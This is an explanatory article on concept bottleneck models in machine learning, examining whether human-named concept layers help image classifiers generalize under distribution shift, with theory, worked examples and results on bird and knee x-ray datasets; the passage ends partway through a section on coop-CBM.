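# Do human-specified concept layers improve out-of-distribution generalization?

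## What is a concept layer, and what counts as generalizing out of distribution?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that predicts in two steps. It first predicts concepts, which are properties that people have named and can judge in the input, and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. An ordinary image classifier predicts a species, such as "Black-billed Cuckoo", directly from pixels. A CBM first scores properties like wing color and beak shape, and a second, usually much simpler, part of the network predicts the species from those scores.

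Researchers built face and animal recognizers with concept layers around 2009, but end-to-end networks, which learn to map inputs to answers without named steps in between, soon beat them on accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design for modern deep networks and gave it its current name. Its main attraction was that people could read the concept layer and correct it. Researchers also hoped it would generalize better. If beaks and wings indicate species in the same way everywhere, a classifier that has to use them should cope better with new data than one that can use the forest behind the bird.

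Testing that hope requires some care with definitions, because "concept model" now includes designs in which the concepts don't constrain the prediction at all. "Distribution shift" is also a broad term. It means any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, and these differences can have little in common.

### The two-part model

Write x for the input, c = (c₁, …, cₖ) for the true values of k concepts, and y for the label. The concept encoder g maps the input to concept scores, and the label predictor f maps those scores to a label:

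ŷ = f(g(x))

The bottleneck is that f receives only the k scores and no other information about x. Koh and colleagues build such a model by resizing one layer of a standard network to k units and adding a loss that trains each unit to match its concept. The model needs concept labels only during training, since afterwards it predicts the concepts itself.

They tried this on two tasks. In the first, a model uses 112 concepts to name the species of a bird in a photograph. In the second, a model uses ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to grade the severity of osteoarthritis in a knee x-ray. In the bird model, g is a large pretrained image network and f is a single linear layer, so each species has one weight per concept.

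Because of this restriction, f cannot distinguish two species that agree on every listed concept, however different they look. Avoiding this problem requires concept completeness, which Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, meaning that once the concepts are known, the image holds almost no further information about the label. He argues that real concept sets are usually incomplete. Most of the variants below exist because of this incompleteness.

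The definition isn't limited to images. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out that a CBM can also consist of a language model that answers a fixed list of questions, which are the concepts, and a rule that maps the answers to a decision.

### Three ways to train it

In *independent* training, g learns to predict c from x, and f separately learns to predict y from the true c. At test time, f receives g's imperfect predictions of c for the first time.

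*Sequential* training fits g first and then fits f on g's outputs, so f can adapt to the errors g tends to make.

*Joint* training fits both at once by minimizing

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

where L_Y measures the error on the label, L_C measures the error on a concept, and λ is the concept-loss weight. Here the label error also changes g. The concept scores can therefore move in whatever direction helps classification, even when that makes them worse as concept scores.

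The weight λ sets how far this can go. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network whose middle units have no particular meaning. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose the value with the best label accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high, which was 0.01 for birds and 1 for knees. On the knee task, 0.01 was far too small. The scores drifted so far from the real concepts that replacing them with the correct values slightly increased the error. Jointly trained CBMs therefore differ depending on λ, and a result under shift at one λ may not hold at another.

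### Correcting a concept

A concept intervention replaces a predicted concept value with a corrected one at test time. For a bird photograph it goes like this:

1. The encoder g produces its scores, and f turns them into a species.
2. A person compares the scores with the photograph and finds a mistake, say a high score for "yellow beak" on a bird whose beak is black.
3. The person overwrites that value and leaves the other scores alone.
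4. The label predictor f runs again on the edited list and outputs a new species.

The encoder does not run again, and no weights change. The edit applies only to the number inside the model and does not depend on whether a black beak *causes* a bird to be a cuckoo.

In the sequential and joint bird models, the third step has no obvious "true" value to enter, because f takes raw scores (logits) that can be any real number. Koh and colleagues set the logit to the 5th percentile of its training values if the concept is absent and to the 95th if it is present. They also correct related concepts together, since a person who reports the wing color has answered every wing-color question at once. These experiments use the dataset's own labels in place of a person, so they simulate someone who never makes a mistake.

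On the knee x-rays, correcting two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a grade from 0 to 3. The independently trained model did slightly worse than the others with no corrections and best once all ten concepts were correct, as expected, since its f was trained on true concepts.

### The bird dataset

Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 CBM papers published since 2020 and found CUB in 72 of them, while the next most common dataset appeared in 22. Much of the evidence on concept layers therefore depends on how this one dataset works.

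In the original release, one crowdworker marked each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes. Because those marks are noisy, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half the crow photographs are marked "black wings", for example, then all of them get that label. They then kept the 112 attributes present in at least ten species. Nearly all later CBM work on CUB uses this version, in which every image of a species has the same concept vector, even if a branch hides the bird's legs.

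This has two consequences for generalization. First, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that a model which recognizes the species can reach 100% concept accuracy by looking up that species' vector, without using the beak or the wing. High concept accuracy on CUB is therefore weak evidence that the model detects concepts. Second, under independent training, f learns from at most 200 distinct concept vectors out of 2¹¹² possible ones, so the training data barely constrain its output for a combination that belongs to none of the 200 species.

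### What reaches the label predictor

A *soft* concept score is a probability or a logit, such as 0.93 for "red wing". A *hard* score is the same number after thresholding, so f receives only yes or no. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that soft scores carry information beyond the concepts they represent, a problem known as concept leakage. Hard scores reduce this leakage but usually lower accuracy.

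The concept embedding model (CEM) goes the other way and gives f more per concept. In the version that Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, introduced, the network computes two vectors from the image for each concept i: vᵢ⁺, for the case where the concept is present, and vᵢ⁻, for the case where it is absent. A scoring function turns the pair into a probability pᵢ, and the model mixes the two vectors accordingly:

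vᵢ = pᵢ · vᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ) · vᵢ⁻

The label predictor f receives all k mixed vectors. To intervene, a person sets pᵢ to 1 or 0. For example, if the model predicted 0.1 for "red wing" but the wing is red, the person sets pᵢ to 1, and f receives vᵢ⁺ instead of a mixture that was nine-tenths vᵢ⁻. During training, the method also randomly replaces some predicted concept values with the true ones, so that f learns to respond to such corrections.

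Both vectors depend on the image, so f still receives many numbers computed from it even after a person has fixed every pᵢ. This is a *bypass*, a path by which information reaches the label predictor without being expressed in the concept scores.

Other designs include a bypass deliberately. A hybrid model adds unnamed units to the concept layer, so the predicted label becomes f(g(x), ψ(x)), where ψ(x) can be anything useful that the network extracts from the image. These units recover accuracy that is lost when the concept set is incomplete. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that they also prevent anyone from cleanly correcting a single concept, because the units may encode their own version of it. The units may also encode the image's background.

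### Concepts without concept labels

Much of the later work attaches a concept layer to an existing network, because labeling every training image with a hundred concepts is expensive.

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) start with a trained network, the backbone, which turns an image x into a feature vector h(x). For each concept, they collect 50 pairs of images with and without it, possibly from a different dataset, and fit a linear boundary between the two sets of feature vectors. The vector qᵢ perpendicular to that boundary represents the concept, and the concept's score for a new image is the projection ⟨h(x), qᵢ⟩ / ‖qᵢ‖². A sparse linear predictor then maps the scores to the label. When a concept has no example images, they use CLIP, a model that maps images and text into the same vector space, and represent the concept by the vector for its name,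 such as "stripes".

When the concepts are not enough, the hybrid version keeps the concept part fixed and trains a second predictor, r, to make up the difference, so the output becomes f(g(x)) + r(h(x)). On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 everyday classes, the original network reached 70.1% accuracy, the post-hoc CBM with 170 concepts 52.0%, and the hybrid 68.0%, so r recovered most of the lost accuracy without using the concepts. The design does keep the two parts separate, so anyone can drop r and measure how well the concepts predict alone.

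Label-free CBMs also automate the choice of concepts. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) prompted the language model GPT-3 for the features most important for recognizing each class, things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They filtered out long phrases, near-duplicates, phrases too close to a class name, and concepts that CLIP hardly detects in the training images. They then fitted a linear layer on the backbone so that each unit rises and falls with CLIP's score for its concept, followed by a sparse linear layer from concepts to classes. With 4,505 concepts, the method reached 72% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard thousand-class image benchmark, compared with 76% for the original network.

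The prompt about things "commonly seen around" an object can add background features to the concept set, and these can still change under distribution shift even though they have been named. The CUB concept set came only from the prompt about important features. More recent methods also reverse the order of work. *Concepts from Representations* (2026), for example, first extracts directions from the backbone and then has a multimodal language model name and score them.

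In many of these systems, a matrix W_c maps features to concepts and a matrix W_f maps concepts to labels, so the whole computation, W_f W_c h(x), is a single matrix applied to the backbone features h(x). Given enough concepts, that matrix can be almost any linear classifier on the backbone, whatever the concepts are. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) showed that linear CBMs scored above 85% on a 100-class version of ImageNet with random strings of letters as their concepts. They propose a nonlinear step inside the concept encoder as a remedy. For a linear model without that step, good accuracy under shift may reflect only a good backbone, and rerunning the experiment with nonsense concepts is an easy way to check.

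### Four kinds of shift

Data are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same distribution as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one. The argument for concept layers assumes that the relation between concepts and label stays the same when the distribution changes. If radiologists revise the grading scale for arthritis, for example, f is wrong no matter how well g detects bone spurs. Four of the shifts that preserve this relation need separate treatment.

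One kind of distribution shift changes a spurious correlation, which is a link between a cue and the label that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. Koh and colleagues built a controlled example called TravelingBirds by cutting each CUB bird out of its photograph and pasting it onto a new background. They paired each species with one randomly chosen type of place for training, then reshuffled the pairings for the test set. All the robins might be against the sky in training and on grassy plains in the test. Waterbirds is a simpler dataset of the same kind, with two classes, waterbirds and landbirds, on water or land backgrounds. Researchers often report worst-group accuracy on such data, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, because average accuracy can be high even when the model gets every waterbird over land wrong. Generalization here depends on g, which may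 itself have learned to predict "red wing" from the background.

**New combinations of known concepts** can appear at test time, such as a bird with red wings and a yellow crown when the training set has both features but never on the same bird. This is harder for both parts of the model, because the encoder may have learned to detect the two features together and f has to extrapolate. How finely people divide up the concepts also matters. In a benchmark of cartoon robots by Skirzyński and colleagues, the training set covers six of ten foot shapes and the test set covers all ten. A layer with a single concept for "pointed or flat feet" can apply it to a new shape, but a layer with one concept for each of the six training shapes cannot express the new shape, because all six concepts are false for it.

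In a **new domain**, the concepts and the task stay the same but the source of the data changes. For example, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took a skin-lesion model built on one set of dermatology images, HAM10000, and tested it on another, from the SIIM-ISIC melanoma challenge. Cameras, patients and the proportion of malignant cases can all differ at once, so these tests are realistic but make it hard to tell why a model failed.

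**Input corruption** such as blur, noise or low resolution weakens the evidence in the image without changing the true concepts or label. The encoder makes more mistakes, and f has to predict the label from the incorrect concepts.

There is no strong reason to expect the same answer for all four, because a layer that keeps the background from influencing a prediction doesn't make a blurred beak easier to recognize.

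### What would count as an improvement

From here on, a concept layer counts as improving OOD generalization if the model that has it is more accurate on the shifted data than a comparable model without it. "Comparable" means the same pretrained backbone, the same training images and a similar effort at tuning. A smaller drop in accuracy is not enough. If a CBM falls from 70% to 58% under shift while an ordinary network falls from 80% to 60%, the CBM loses less accuracy but is still less accurate on the shifted data.

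A CBM's accuracy with human help is different from its accuracy on its own. Skirzyński and colleagues define "gain" as a CBM's accuracy *after* interventions minus the accuracy of an end-to-end network. On the robot test, which used unseen foot shapes, a CBM with the right concepts scored 84.5% on its own, below the end-to-end network's 88%. It scored 92% once a simulated perfect annotator had corrected every concept. That improvement is useful to someone with an expert at hand, but it came from the annotator's corrections.

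A concept bottleneck model (CBM) differs from an ordinary network in two ways. It trains on concept labels, and it forces its prediction through a bottleneck of those concepts. The concept labels might well help by themselves, by drawing the network's features towards wings and beaks, for example. Separating the two effects requires a third model that uses the concept labels only as an auxiliary loss. This model predicts the concepts and the task label side by side from shared features, so its task prediction doesn't depend on the predicted concepts.

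Koh and colleagues trained such a model, which they call "multitask", and their results on unshifted test data show why it belongs in the comparison. Lower is better in both columns, and the knee figures are root-mean-square errors.

| Model | Uses concept labels | Label passes through concepts | Bird species error | Knee grade error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | no | no | 17.5% | 0.441 |
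| Auxiliary loss | yes | no | 16.2% | 0.425 |
| Joint CBM | yes | yes | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Sequential CBM | yes | yes | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Independent CBM | yes | yes | 24.0% | 0.435 |

On birds, the concept labels alone lowered the error by 1.3 points, and adding the joint bottleneck then raised it by 3.7. On knees, the joint CBM beat the standard model by 0.023, but the auxiliary loss achieved 0.016 of that gain without a bottleneck. The remaining 0.007 is within the variation between training runs.

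Koh and colleagues left the auxiliary-loss model out of the rest of their experiments, including the test with reshuffled backgrounds, because it does not support interventions. Any advantage over the standard model in that test could therefore come from the labels, the layer, or both.

Post-hoc and label-free models need the same kind of control, though their extra information comes from elsewhere. The natural comparison for a post-hoc CBM is a plain linear classifier on the same backbone. A label-free CBM has also learned from CLIP's scores, so a fair baseline should also be trained with those scores as an auxiliary target. If a model has a bypass that can be switched off, the concept layer should be judged by the model's accuracy under shift with the bypass off.

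## Why might naming the concepts help under shift?

Concept layers may help under shift because species share properties. If every robin in the training set stands against the sky, a network that learns species directly can identify robins from the sky behind them. A concept encoder has to learn properties such as "black wing" instead. Black-winged birds of many species appear against many backgrounds, so no single background is a good sign of a black wing. Koh and colleagues explain their CBMs' lower error on TravelingBirds this way.

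The background can still help predict the concept, though. If each species has its own type of background, an encoder could memorize the forty types that go with black-winged species without detecting wings at all. The argument is only that detecting the wing is easier to learn, which is plausible when forty species share a concept but much less so when two do.

The label predictor f may also learn a relationship that is more stable across settings than the one a direct model learns. For example, radiologists in every hospital grade osteoarthritis by looking for features such as bone spurs. *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2024) also argues that people formed their concepts across far more varied situations than any training set contains, so human concepts are unlikely to be entangled with one dataset's quirks. This is a good argument about the concepts,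 but it does not apply to a concept detector that a network learned from one dataset.

Naming a variable can make an unstable relation stable. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (2020) gives the example of predicting heart disease from obesity. If smoking habits differ between the training and test populations, the link between obesity and heart disease differs too. But people with the same smoking habits and the same obesity have the same risk of heart disease in both populations. In the paper's method, annotators supply such missing variables for the training data only, and standard techniques then handle the changed mix of inputs. The benefit comes from naming the variable and doesn't require a bottleneck.

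### What the argument assumes

For a CBM to work on shifted data, three things have to hold:

- The concept encoder g stays accurate on the new inputs.
- The relation between concepts and label stays the same.
- The concept set is complete enough to determine the label.

Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, make this precise for CBMs that assign a probability to every combination of concept values and average the label prediction over them. Assuming completeness, they prove that

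label error ≤ concept error + label-predictor error

where each error is an average KL divergence, a measure of how far a predicted distribution is from the true one. Under shift, the averages run over the shifted data. The encoder therefore has to be good on the new images, and f, which learned from the old ones, has to match the new relation between concepts and label. The bound contains no term for a direct model, so it can show that a CBM is accurate but not that it is the better choice.

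The encoder is the part most obviously at risk. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) defines a "low-level" shift as one that leaves the distribution of concept scores unchanged, and lists noise, blur and pixelization as examples. But blur doesn't fit this definition if it makes the encoder give striped wings a lower score for "striped".

Chen and Zhao turned test images upside down. In one task, the concepts are two handwritten digits and the label is their sum. Concept accuracy fell from over 92% to below 20% for every model they tried. On five yes-or-no attributes of celebrity faces, it fell from over 85% to roughly 50%, which is about chance. The digit test is slightly unfair because an upside-down 6 is a 9, but a face keeps its attributes when inverted. In a third test, they gave each digit its own color in training and reversed the pairing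 at test time, and concept accuracy fell below 40%.

A concept detector can also rely on evidence for a different concept. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found that concept-based models infer the color of a bird's tail from its body or head. This works when the colors match, but a misleading head color can make several concept predictions wrong at once. Training on more varied combinations of concepts reduced the problem.

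A CBM doesn't automatically do better under smaller changes either. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, used an image generator to alter pictures of birds and counted how often the predicted species changed. At every strength of alteration, a post-hoc CBM changed its prediction more often than an ordinary classifier with the same backbone. Only the difference after swapping five of the fifteen concepts remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. That difference is hard to interpret, because a bird with five altered properties may really resemble another species. On a dataset of ten everyday classes, both models almost never changed their predictions.

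The relation between concepts and label can change even when g predicts the concepts perfectly. Koh and colleagues note that a concept need not cause the label; swelling, for example, could be a useful sign of arthritis without causing it. Suppose 80% of arthritic knees are swollen, as are 20% of other knees. In a clinic where half the knees are arthritic, a swollen knee is arthritic with probability 0.8. In a general practice where one knee in ten is arthritic, the probability is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. The only change is how common arthritis is, but a label predictor trained in the clinic will greatly overestimate the probability of arthritis in the general practice.

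An incomplete set of concepts is a less obvious problem. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores et al., 2025) removed selected concepts from two synthetic diagnostic datasets. A linear CBM dropped from 71.2% to 56.0% on one and from 62.7% to 52.7% on the other, while a network without concepts stayed at 71.0% and 62.8%. Concept embedding models (CEMs), which have a bypass, ended only about a point behind that network on both. This test had no distribution shift, but an incomplete CBM can start so far behind a network without concepts that it still does worse under shift, even if its concepts remain reliable.

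### A case where concepts provably save data

Koh and colleagues analyzed a linear setting in which a concept layer helps. The input X has d independent, normally distributed coordinates with variance σ_X². The k concepts and the label follow

C = XB + ε₁ and Y = Cb + ε₂

where B is a d-by-k matrix of weights and b a vector of k weights. The noise in each concept has variance σ_C² and the noise in the label has variance σ_Y². To simplify the algebra, the columns of B are perpendicular with length 1, and b has length 1.

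The CBM is the independently trained kind. It estimates B from n inputs with concept labels, and b from n separate examples of concepts with task labels. The standard model estimates the product Bb directly from n inputs with task labels. A model's excess error is its mean squared error minus that of the best possible predictor, which knows B and b but cannot predict the noise. As n grows,

excess error of CBM / excess error of standard model ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

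The right side is an upper bound. The exact limit multiplies the k/d term by σ_X² / (σ_X² + σ_C²), which is close to 1 when the concepts have little noise.

The formula follows from the fact that excess error in regression is roughly the number of weights times the noise variance, divided by n. The standard model estimates d weights from data with both kinds of noise, so its excess error is d(σ_Y² + σ_C²)/n. The CBM also estimates d weights per concept, but only concept noise affects those estimates, which adds dσ_C²/n. Label noise affects only the estimates of another k weights, which adds about kσ_Y²/n.

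With d = 1,000 input dimensions, k = 10 concepts, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the bound is (0.01 + 0.1)/1.1 = 0.10, so the CBM has a tenth of the standard model's excess error. If the two noise levels are swapped, the bound becomes (0.001 + 1)/1.1 = 0.91, and the CBM barely improves on the standard model. A concept layer helps most here when the concepts are few and much easier to predict than the label.

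Even when the CBM's excess error is a tenth of the standard model's, its total error can be only slightly lower. With the first set of numbers (σ_X² = 1 and n = 100,000), the mean squared error is about 1.111 for the standard model and 1.101 for the CBM. The totals are close because each includes 1.1 of unavoidable noise.

This result concerns data efficiency without shift. Training and test inputs come from the same distribution, the setting contains no misleading cue, and with enough data both models converge to the same predictor. The CBM also receives an additional dataset of concept labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the bottleneck's effect. Koh and colleagues found a similar gain in practice on the knee x-ray task, where a sequential CBM trained on 25% of the data performed about as well as a standard model trained on all of it. On birds, the joint CBM was only slightly ahead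 of the standard model when data were scarce. Better estimates may well help on shifted data too, but any other method that reduces the amount of data needed would also help.

### Which concepts to name

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar come closer to addressing shift. They study CBMs built on CLIP, where an image is a vector x with d coordinates and each concept is a direction in the same space. They assume that the true label is ω*x, a linear function without noise, and that image vectors are isotropic, meaning equally spread in all directions. Their derivation covers n training examples with n below d.

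Their first theorem compares the risk (expected squared error) of a model using a concept set C, written R_C, with the risk R_b of a linear model on the full vector:

R_C = [1 − n(d − |C|) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] · R_b + n · [1/d + (d − n) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] · ε

Here |C| is the number of concepts, and ε, which measures incompleteness, is the squared length of the part of ω* that no combination of the concepts can express. If ε = 0, the concept model has the lower risk, and using fewer concepts lowers it further. With d = 512 and n = 100, the multiplier on R_b is 0.81 for 20 concepts and 0.88 for 200. The multiplier on ε rises from 0.35 at n = 100 to 0.95 at n = 400, so gaps in the concept set add more to the risk as data accumulate.

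The proof replaces the pseudoinverse of a matrix product with a product of pseudoinverses, which is not valid in general. The resulting formula describes a model that fits weights on the full vector and then discards whatever the concepts can't express, whereas a CBM fits its weights on the concept scores alone. With a complete concept set and at least |C| examples, a CBM would recover ω* exactly in this noiseless setting, so the formula understates the benefit there. For incomplete sets, the formula's numbers are not reliable. The qualitative trade-off does appear in experiments. On birds, food and textures, the CBM beat a linear classifier on the same CLIP vectors when there were fewer than about ten images per class, and did worse when images were plentiful.

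The second theorem concerns spurious correlations. Let z₁, …, z_m be the directions of confounders, such as "indoor", that influence both the image and the label. For a linear model that uses a single concept c, the size of the bias in the least-squares estimate is proportional to the length of the vector

(⟨c, z₁⟩, …, ⟨c, z_m⟩)

The bias is zero exactly when c is perpendicular to every confounder. For example, if "floppy ears" is perpendicular to "indoor", moving a picture along the "indoor" direction doesn't change its floppy-ears score.

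The conditions are demanding, however. The setting is linear and Gaussian, and the proof treats ⟨c, z⟩ as the statistical association between concept and confounder, which is correct if the image vectors are isotropic. Spurious correlation makes them anisotropic. For example, if nearly all the training dogs are outdoors, scores for "floppy ears" and "outdoor" rise together even when the two directions are perpendicular. A perpendicular direction therefore keeps the background out of the concept score but doesn't guarantee unbiased weights in f.

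Noisy concept scores create another problem. If a concept's true values have variance v and the detector adds noise with variance u, least squares shrinks that concept's weight by a factor v/(v + u), and the other weights change to compensate. With v = 1 and u = 0.25, the factor is 0.8. If a shift raises u to 1, the right factor becomes 0.5, but f still uses the weight it learned with 0.8.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar tested their concept bottleneck model (CBM) on MetaShift, a collection of everyday photographs grouped by context. In one task, the training photographs show dogs on boats or with surfboards, and the test photographs show dogs on shelves. The CBM beat the linear model trained on CLIP vectors in all 12 tasks of this kind, usually by more than ten percentage points. In another test, they trained the models on 750 small images and tested them on ImageNet images of the same ten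 classes. The CBM scored 78.8% and the linear model 70.4%.

These gains over a baseline with the same backbone are real, but it is less clear that they come from excluding the background. The MetaShift baseline was linear regression with no penalty on large weights, and cutting hundreds of inputs down to a few dozen concepts stabilizes such a model whatever the concepts are. A penalized baseline, or a CBM with random directions, would help separate the two explanations. The theory doesn't settle the question either, since it treats small samples, confounders and noisy concepts separately.

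### Three detectors and a majority vote

A small example shows how much depends on the way detectors fail. Suppose species A has a yellow crown, red wings and a forked tail, while species B has none of these. The model answers "A" if at least two of its three detectors fire. If each detector is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the label is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

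If three detectors err independently and each is correct with probability p = 0.95, their majority vote is correct 99.3% of the time. If a shift lowers p to 0.70, the vote is correct 78.4% of the time, still better than any single detector. But if all three detectors rely on the same cue, such as head color, and therefore err together, the vote corrects nothing, and the same shift lowers label accuracy from 95% to 70%.

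A direct model might rely only on a cue, such as a background that matched the species in 95% of training images. If the background matches only half the time after the shift, the direct model's accuracy falls to 50%. The CBM's accuracy is then 28 points higher with independent errors and 20 points higher with shared ones.

The vote helps because the three concepts are redundant. A bird with only two of the marks still counts as A, but if a detector misses one of them, the vote is wrong unless the third detector falsely reports the absent mark. If each detector is right with probability p, the label is right with probability p² + 2p(1 − p)². Under shift, this falls from 90.7% to 61.6%, which is below the accuracy of the individual detectors.

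The comparison reverses when cues are tied more closely to the concepts than to the label. Suppose the three marks occur independently, each in half of all birds, and the label is still their majority. In training, each mark has its own cue that matches it 95% of the time: the type of perch for the crown, the season for the wings and the camera for the tail. Each cue matches the label only 72.5% of the time, because any one mark agrees with the majority in three cases out of four. The bird's silhouette, which is not a named concept, matches the label 90% of the time before and after the shift.

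Suppose the direct model and each concept detector learn the single feature that best predicts their own target. The direct model learns the silhouette and scores 90% both before and after a shift that makes the three cues random. The concept encoder learns those cues, so the CBM's label accuracy is 92.9% in training but falls to 50% after the shift. Anyone choosing between the two models on ordinary test data would have picked the CBM.

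Real networks mix many features, so the differences would be less stark, but Koh and colleagues state the same condition for their own result. They expect a CBM to be more robust when training artifacts correlate more with the label than with the concepts, and they do not expect an arbitrary concept set to help.

### Building in the causes

Causal concept models are designed to keep the relation between concepts and label stable. An ordinary CBM lets every concept influence the label, including those merely correlated with it. De Felice and colleagues instead arrange the concepts and the label in a causal graph and compute each variable from its direct causes. An algorithm proposes the graph from data, and a language model with access to documents then determines the arrows that the data leave ambiguous. A separate network computes the weights on the arrows from the image, so information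 from the image can still affect the label without passing through the concepts.

The design was tested on colored digits, with the task of telling odd from even. All the odd digits were green in training, and all the even ones were green at test time. The language model correctly deleted the arrow from color to parity in the graph. The causal model still failed on the test set, as did all the others, because the graph protected its label predictor but not its encoder, which had still picked up the color. When the experimenters supplied the true digit, the causal model reached about 90%, the largest improvement of any model.

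The graph can also be wrong. The procedure made 7 errors on a biological network with 17 true arrows, and 22 errors on a weather network with 66.

Chen and Zhao use a causal graph to spread the effect of a correction. When a person fixes one concept, their model combines the encoder's predictions for the other concepts with what the graph implies about them:

combined probability ∝ (encoder's probability)^(1−α) × (graph's probability)^α

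To predict the uncorrected concepts, the model uses only the encoder at α = 0 and only the graph at α = 1. It did best with α = 0.3 on ordinary images, but on upside-down images its accuracy rose all the way to α = 1. With α set to 0.9 and one digit corrected, it beat the next-best model by 23 points on the addition task. The graph was reliable there because the experimenters drew the training and test digits from the same causal network. Without a correction, the graph doesn't help with the shift, because the model then predicts in the same way as its non-causal version.

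## What happens when a misleading background changes?

The best-known evidence that a concept layer helps under shift comes from TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which Koh and colleagues reshuffled which background appears with each species between training and test. The Black-billed Cuckoo, for example, is on a forest path in training and in a coffee shop at test time.

This test is harsher than one with random backgrounds because every test background was paired with a different species during training. A network that relied only on the background would get every picture wrong, while random guessing would be right once in 200 tries on average.

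The table compares the results with those on ordinary CUB. Species error is the share of birds a model misidentifies, and concept error is the share of the 112 concept values it gets wrong.

| Model | Species error, ordinary CUB | Species error, TravelingBirds | Concept error, ordinary CUB | Concept error, TravelingBirds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 17.5% | 62.7% | none predicted | none predicted |
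| Auxiliary loss | 16.2% | not tested | not reported | not tested |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

On ordinary CUB, the CBMs' error rates were 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points higher than the standard model's. On the shifted data, TravelingBirds, their error rates were 13 to 14.5 points lower, a difference far larger than the variation between training runs.

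The CBMs still misidentified about half the birds. The standard model identified 37.3% correctly, and it can't have got any of those answers from the background alone, so it had learned more about birds than its score suggests.

The two species columns don't show how much each model's error rose when the backgrounds changed, because the models in one column trained on different pictures from those in the other. Koh and colleagues don't report the error for pasted birds that keep their training scenes. The standard model would presumably do very well there, since the scene predicts the species.

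### Why the scene is harder to learn through concepts

A model with a bottleneck can still learn the shortcut, because the training scene determines the species and, with it, all 112 concepts. If the network's features already include a detector for each of the 200 scene types, it needs only a single linear layer to predict "black wing" from the scene, by adding up the detectors for scenes that go with black-winged species.

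The concepts do make each individual scene a much weaker clue. If all 200 species have equally many pictures and m of them share a concept, the correlation between that concept and any one of its scenes is

r = √((200 − m) / (199 · m))

The value of r is 1 for a species label (m = 1), 0.31 for a concept that ten species share, and 0.14 for one that forty share. By contrast, a visible black wing is a good clue to "black wing" in all forty species, so a model should learn to use the wing before it learns the forty background scenes. This quantifies Koh and colleagues' explanation and implies that rare concepts get less protection than common ones.

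The concept errors suggest that the protection was partial. An error of about 7% on 112 concepts means roughly eight wrong concepts per picture on average, twice as many as on ordinary CUB. Judging by the error and F1 scores that Koh and colleagues report on ordinary CUB, about a fifth of the concept values are "present", so a model that always answered "absent" would make about 22 mistakes per picture. The encoder did much better, but eight mistakes is a lot for a label predictor that has to tell apart 200 species, many of them similar.

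Concept error and species error also rose together. If all the concept mistakes fell on misnamed birds, those birds would have an average of 16 or 17 wrong concepts each on both ordinary CUB and TravelingBirds. The encoder may tend to predict the whole set of concepts belonging to one species, and so get them right or wrong together. But mistakes scattered across many birds could produce the same averages. A direct test would check whether the wrong concepts match the species that appeared against the same background in training, but Koh and colleagues don't report one.

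There is some direct evidence that concept representations include information about the background. *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the vectors that a concept embedding model (CEM) computes for the original CUB test pictures with its vectors for TravelingBirds, where the same birds are cut out and pasted onto different backgrounds. The vectors often changed considerably. Some of that change could come from the cutting and pasting itself, and a vector can change without changing the predicted species.

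Cai and colleagues then trained a variant with separate features for information irrelevant to the concepts. They also trained it to represent the same concept with similar vectors in different pictures. They report that it beat their baselines, especially when the background changed.

The choice of concepts matters too. Koh and colleagues called TravelingBirds a "toy experiment" and did not expect "an arbitrary set of concepts" to help. All 112 CUB concepts describe the bird. If the list had included "near water" or "in a forest", the label predictor could have used the background through those concepts. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports that, on the simpler Waterbirds dataset, retraining with only bird concepts raised worst-group performance, while retraining with only background concepts lowered it.

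### Birds on colored backgrounds

A second experiment replaced the scenes with plain colors. *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, 2023) gave each CUB species a random background color that appeared in 80% of its training pictures. One test set kept the 80% rate, and the other lowered it to 30%.

They were mainly testing a new design, coop-CBM, which adds a temporary second label predictor. During training, this extra predictor h estimates the species directly from the network's features, alongside the concept encoder g. The final answer still comes from the concepts through the label predictor f. The loss is

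α · L_C(g(x), c) + β · L_Y(h(x), y) + L_Y(f(g(x)), y)

with α and β both set to 0.01. The idea is that h teaches the shared features things about the species that the concept labels leave out.

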